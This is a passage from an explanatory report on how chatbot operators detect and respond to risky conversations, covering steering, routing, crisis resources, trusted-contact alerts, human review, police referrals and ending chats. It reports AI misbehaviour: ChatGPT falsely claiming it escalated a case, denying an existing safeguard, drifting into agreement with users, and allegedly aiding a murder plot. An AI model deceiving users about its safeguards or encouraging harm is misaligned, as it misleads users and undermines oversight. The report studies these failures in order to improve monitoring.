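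Models that more often acknowledged the conflict did not give safer advice. Qwen2.5-7B acknowledged it in 51% of cases and then gave dangerous advice in 67%, while Mistral-7B acknowledged it in 12% and gave dangerous advice in 18%. Telling the models that they could express uncertainty had opposite effects on two of them.

| Model | Conflict acknowledged | Dangerous advice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% to 87% | 67% to 35% |
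| Llama 3 8B | 24% to 92% | 39% to 47% |

The percentages are unreliable. The automated judge overstated the danger by a factor of two to four, and a reply could count as acknowledging a conflict merely because it contained the word "however". But human raters found the same general pattern. In a small sample of replies in which a larger Qwen model acknowledged the conflict, they judged 91% of the recommendations dangerous. A monitor should therefore not cancel an alarm just because a reply contains cautious language.

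Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with activations in *Detection Without Correction*. They trained probes to detect when a model would answer a trivia question wrongly, then tried to steer the model by pushing its activations along the direction the probe had found. The probes worked moderately well in the larger models, with AUROCs of about 0.66 to 0.73, but steering did not correct a single wrong answer in seven models at any of six strengths.

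This result does not rule out steering in general. Roy and colleagues changed one layer at one position, just before the answer, whereas Lu and colleagues needed several layers and capped every token. The models were also small, and six of the seven had no training as assistants. More importantly, steering cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. Returning a model to its assistant character is easier, since it has already learned to behave that way.

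A direction that reveals a problem may not fix it, because it may accompany the problem without causing it. Operators therefore need to test the intervention separately from the detector. Wang and colleagues suggest issuing the reminder during known attacks before deployment and checking whether fewer of them succeed.

### Is it fair to steer without telling the user?

Chatbot operators already steer their models with system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Users can often learn only part of what these prompts contain. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of Claude's core prompt but not the versions used in other chats. Steering during a conversation differs because it responds to something about the particular user, who may be wrongly suspected and has no chance to object.

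There are good reasons not to announce every intervention. A fraudster who knew which question had triggered the feedback could reword the question. Someone who believes a conspiracy is trying to silence the chatbot might take an announcement as proof. And if the system only keeps the model in the character its operator advertised, as activation capping is meant to do, the user gets roughly the service they expected.

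Secrecy is harder to justify when it gives the user a false impression of the answer. One of TrajSafe's interventions has the assistant provide only the part of an answer that seems safe. If the assistant doesn't say that it left something out, a security researcher may rely on incomplete instructions. Asking about the user's purpose avoids this problem, because the user can see the question and respond. Secretly looking for symptoms of mental illness seems worse than either, since the symptoms are private and the user cannot correct a mistake.

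A reasonable minimum would be for the operator to tell users in advance that the system may steer conversations, never deny it when asked, and never present a shortened answer as complete. The operator should also log each intervention and the reason for it. The transcript can serve as the log for a written reminder, but a change to activations needs a separate log because the transcript doesn't show that the model was steered.

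## When should the system tell the user, hand over or end the conversation?

Steering keeps the conversation between the user and the model. An operator can also tell the user about the problem, hand the conversation or an alert to another model or to people, or end the chat. Companies have published much more about when they take these steps than about whether the steps help.

### Telling the user

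In the conversation that began with a cover letter, the system could notify the user that the chat has moved from job applications to the model's inner life, and that the model is now writing in character. The user can then supply context the monitor may lack, such as that the spirit is part of a game. The closest experiment found small benefits from showing Reddit users a warning while they drafted a reply, but those users were arguing with other people rather than talking to an AI.

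A notice about the user's state of mind can humiliate them, especially if it is wrong, so it is probably safer to describe the conversation. The user can check a claim like "You have been here for six hours and the model has agreed with everything", but "you may be losing touch with reality" is a diagnosis. If the user is a suspected attacker, the notice should not reveal what triggered it, but the chatbot can still say truthfully what it won't do, such as write messages in a real bank's name.

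The application should display such notices itself, because models don't reliably describe their own safeguards. ChatGPT falsely told Allan Brooks that it had escalated his case. It can also deny a safeguard that exists. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer asked ChatGPT's voice mode about its feature for alerting a trusted contact, and it suggested she was thinking of another app.

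### Suggesting a break or a fresh chat

Since at least August 2025, ChatGPT has nudged people to take a break during very long sessions. The nudge depends only on length, so it has the same weaknesses as Claude's long-conversation reminder, but it is visible to the user and contains no accusation.

When the model has drifted, starting a new chat helps more than taking a break. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards. A new chat would probably restore the earlier behaviour, but without a safety summary the model would have no record that the user had mentioned suicide. Someone who has just confided something painful may also hear "let's start a new chat" as a request to go away.

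### Passing the conversation to a more careful model

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) describes a plan to send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI justified this with tests in which reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently, but those tests did not measure how real conversations went after a switch.

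OpenAI was testing the router by the end of September 2025. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the router switches models for one message at a time and that ChatGPT names the active model when asked. Per-message switching suits a sudden crisis better than gradual drift. Suppose a user mentions suicide at turn 30 and the careful model answers. At turn 31 the user writes only "ok, thanks", and the router may return the conversation to the model that had been agreeing with the user for 29 turns. Keeping the careful model for the next ten turns would avoid this, although replies would be slower. The careful model also receives the old transcript, which gives it some tendency to continue as before.

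Turley was responding to strong reactions over GPT-4o, an older model known for its warmth. A person who opens up to a warm model and suddenly gets replies in a different tone may conclude that being honest was a mistake. Still, switching models seems the best response when the model has drifted and the user has done nothing wrong, because it replaces what is failing and nobody else has to read the chat.

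### Showing crisis resources

When someone expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT is trained to suggest professional help, including the 988 line in the US and Samaritans in the UK. In Anthropic's chat application, a classifier scans active conversations and can trigger a banner with helplines from ThroughLine, a crisis-support company. According to Anthropic, the banner can also appear when a user wants to help someone else or is writing fiction about suicide. It may offer a digital safety plan, which sets out what the user can do when suicidal thoughts come up.

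A low threshold makes sense for a banner showing crisis resources because a novelist who doesn't need it can ignore it. The evidence concerns whether the resources appear. Common Sense Media (2026) found that Claude offered them when testers posing as teenagers signalled a crisis, and kept doing so when the testers pushed back or changed the subject. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that ChatGPT's mode for teenagers did worse, missing more than one in four of the referrals that testers thought necessary. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, and its funders include makers of some of the products it rates.

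Neither test could show whether people in crisis use the resources. A phone number in place of a reply can also feel dismissive, so the chatbot should give the number and keep talking.

### Alerting a parent or a trusted contact

OpenAI introduced alerts for parents of teenagers in September 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) extended the idea to adults in May 2026:

1. The user names an adult, who has a week to accept.
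2. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start that conversation themselves.
3. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the situation, aiming to take less than an hour.
4. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a brief message that self-harm came up, with no chat details.

This design limits several of the harms an alert can do, because the user agreed to the alert in advance, hears about it first, and keeps the transcript private. An hour is quick for a human review but too slow for an emergency, so the chatbot still has to give the emergency number immediately.

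The main weakness is that people have to set the feature up beforehand. NPR found that ChatGPT did not mention it to a new user. OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention nonprofit, told NPR that people in her peer support groups had wanted an option like this that they could set up while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden and so are reluctant to name anyone. People who confide only in a chatbot, as Sophie Rottenberg did, may be the least likely to sign up.

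Alerts to parents of teenagers seem to have a different problem. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent account received an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The institute infers that alerts depend on accumulated history, not on how serious a message is. OpenAI disputes the findings and, according to Tech Times UK, has defended how it links accounts.

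If the institute is right, the alerts behave like a CUSUM with a very high threshold, and they need a second rule that responds immediately to a single unmistakable message. Alerting parents is also risky at any threshold, because some teenagers are distressed because of a parent.

### Sending the conversation to a human reviewer

OpenAI described its review process in April 2026. Automated systems flag an account or a conversation, and trained staff review the flagged material alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the account or pass the case on for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. Users can appeal against a ban.

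Reading in context suits gradual drift, as in the pensioner conversation, but it takes time that OpenAI's small review team already lacked.

Handing a conversation over to people reduces the user's privacy. Al-Sibai reported for the news site Futurism that many users were furious when OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that staff review some chats and may contact the police. Nobody seems to have measured how many people now confide less.

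### Contacting the authorities

Police said an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge in February 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had flagged and banned the suspect's account the previous June without telling the police. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the law firm Edelson, cites Wall Street Journal reporting that about a dozen employees had reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police.

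O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government in a letter that the company had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" its rules then required for a referral to the police. OpenAI has since loosened those rules, so a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before being referred, and O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account today. The suspect had also used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the police released the suspect's name. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police.

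The monitor's warning came eight months early, so detection worked. It is harder to say whether the reviewers' decision was unreasonable at the time, because that depends on how many similar accounts they had seen that led to no harm, and OpenAI has not published this number. Looser rules will also mean that more users who would have harmed no one are reported to the police.

A referral to law enforcement can lead to a user's arrest and detention. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes the arrest in Brazil of a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without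 ChatGPT's replies.

If that is true, investigators received the user's messages without the model's replies. In a conversation that had drifted, the replies would show whether the model had encouraged the plan, so an operator that refers a conversation should hand over both sides.

Referrals are still rare. With a billion weekly users, 200 referrals in a quarter is about one for every five million users. In August 2025, OpenAI said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. A police visit can also frighten or endanger somebody in distress, which is another good reason for caution.

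### Ending the chat

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) announced the best-known example of an AI ending conversations. In August 2025, the two models became able to end chats with persistently abusive users, mainly because Anthropic thought Claude may have welfare worth protecting. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* reports that Claude does this as a last resort after several refusals, or when a user asks for it. The Decoder's reporter tried to trigger the feature and failed. Once Claude ends a chat, it locks, but the user can open a new one or branch off from an earlier message. AI News' *Claude Models Can Now End Conversations in Extreme Cases, Says Anthropic* explains that Claude does not end chats that show signs of self-harm or crisis.

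OpenAI announced a measure with a broader trigger on October 30, 2026. ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). OpenAI planned to start introducing these safeguards within weeks. Bot Mutiny notes that the announcement did not define the warning signs. OpenAI was still working on a way to notify parents when it pauses a teenager's account.

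Other companies have restricted whole groups of users, which avoids the need to detect anything. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop open-ended chats for everyone under 18, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. Meta said in January 2026 that it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready. Google took a milder approach in 2025 and began notifying parents when a child under 13 first used its Gemini chatbot, whether or not the child showed signs of distress.

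A determined user can start a new chat seconds after the system ends one. In TurnGate's tests, attackers who could keep retrying after a block succeeded far more often. A ban did not keep the Tumbler Ridge suspect off ChatGPT either. The operator therefore has to carry the evidence over to the user's next chat. For someone in crisis, locking the chat may take away the only place where they were talking about the crisis.

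### What the law requires

California's SB 243 and New York's law on AI companions were the first American statutes to require some of these steps. Both cover chatbots that can sustain something like a relationship, but not ordinary customer-service bots. The table shows the main duties in each law as enacted.

| | California SB 243 | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 2026 | November 2025 |
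| Telling users that it is an AI | When a reasonable person might think it is human, and always for known minors | At the start, and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation |
| Break reminders | At least every three hours for known minors | None |
| Crisis protocol | Must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service; the operator must publish the protocol | Must detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to a crisis service |
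| Reporting | Yearly count of crisis referrals to the state, from July 2027 | None |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue | State attorney general |

The laws' triggers are elapsed time and expressions of suicidal thoughts, so an operator could comply with both laws without looking for drift. A reminder every three hours would have appeared up to 100 times in Brooks's 300 hours with ChatGPT, but he already knew he was talking to an AI. He needed to be told that the mathematics was wrong. California's yearly count will also be hard to interpret, because a high number could mean good detection, many users in crisis or many false alarms.

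Neither law requires an operator to alert a parent or the police. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) argues for a duty to report clear threats, with an independent body of experts to judge the difficult ones. It concedes that such a duty might not have resolved a case like Tumbler Ridge, where the threat was not clearly imminent.

Lawsuits put more direct pressure on operators to act on warnings. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. Their complaint alleges that the company's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nothing stopped the conversations. If that is right, the monitor detected the risk, but nobody had connected it to a response, much as with Brooks. Another suit, described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and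 then helped her plan to kill him. The companies' liability is unsettled.

Such cases may push operators to raise too many alarms. The family of someone who died after a missed warning has an obvious reason to sue, but someone an operator wrongly reported, or who stopped confiding in a chatbot, will often have no practical remedy.

### One conversation with two dangerous readings

Suppose a user asks for help with a resignation letter and says their manager has ruined their life. A few turns later, the user asks how to find out which evenings the manager works alone, then writes that after Friday none of this will matter. Perhaps a new job starts on Monday and the user wants to hand in the letter privately. The user could also be planning to attack the manager, or to die by suicide.

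The table shows sensible responses at three levels of confidence. The percentages are the probability of serious harm, and responses with greater downsides require a higher probability.

| Probability | Evidence points to an attack | Evidence points to suicide |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Help with the letter, leave out the manager's movements and ask what happens on Friday | Help with the letter, and ask what happens on Friday and how the user is coping |
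| 5% | Refuse to discuss the manager's movements, switch to a more careful model and send the chat to a reviewer | Ask directly about suicide, show a helpline, and switch to a more careful model that stays in the conversation |
| 70% | Have staff review the chat urgently, end it and contact the police if the reviewers agree | Keep talking, give the emergency number, have staff review the chat urgently and alert the trusted contact if they agree |

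The right responses to a possible attacker and a possibly suicidal user are nearly the same at 1% risk, when one question serves both purposes, but almost opposite at 70%. Withdrawing the model's help makes an attack harder, but ending the conversation with a suicidal user may cut off their only remaining contact. A suicidal user should also know that a friend may call, while an attacker who knows that a report is coming can hide evidence or act sooner.

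A monitor often cannot tell which reading is right. Ending the chat is then justified only if

P(attack) × harm averted > P(suicide) × harm caused

Suppose ending the chat averts only 2 units of harm if the user is an attacker, because an attacker can open another chat, and causes 10 units if the user is suicidal. Ending it would then do more good than harm only if the user is more than five times as likely to be an attacker as to be suicidal. Withholding the manager's schedule and showing a helpline are reasonable in both cases, so the system should do both before it considers ending the chat.

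Both readings can also be true of the same person. OECD's *ChatGPT Alerts Authorities to Suspected Child Harm Plot in Brazil* (2026) reports that the Brazilian man discussed harming himself as well as his son. A rule that ends chats about violence will sometimes shut out a suicidal user, so the locked screen should at least show a helpline and a way to reach a person. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a similar approach to child sexual abuse, with interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help.
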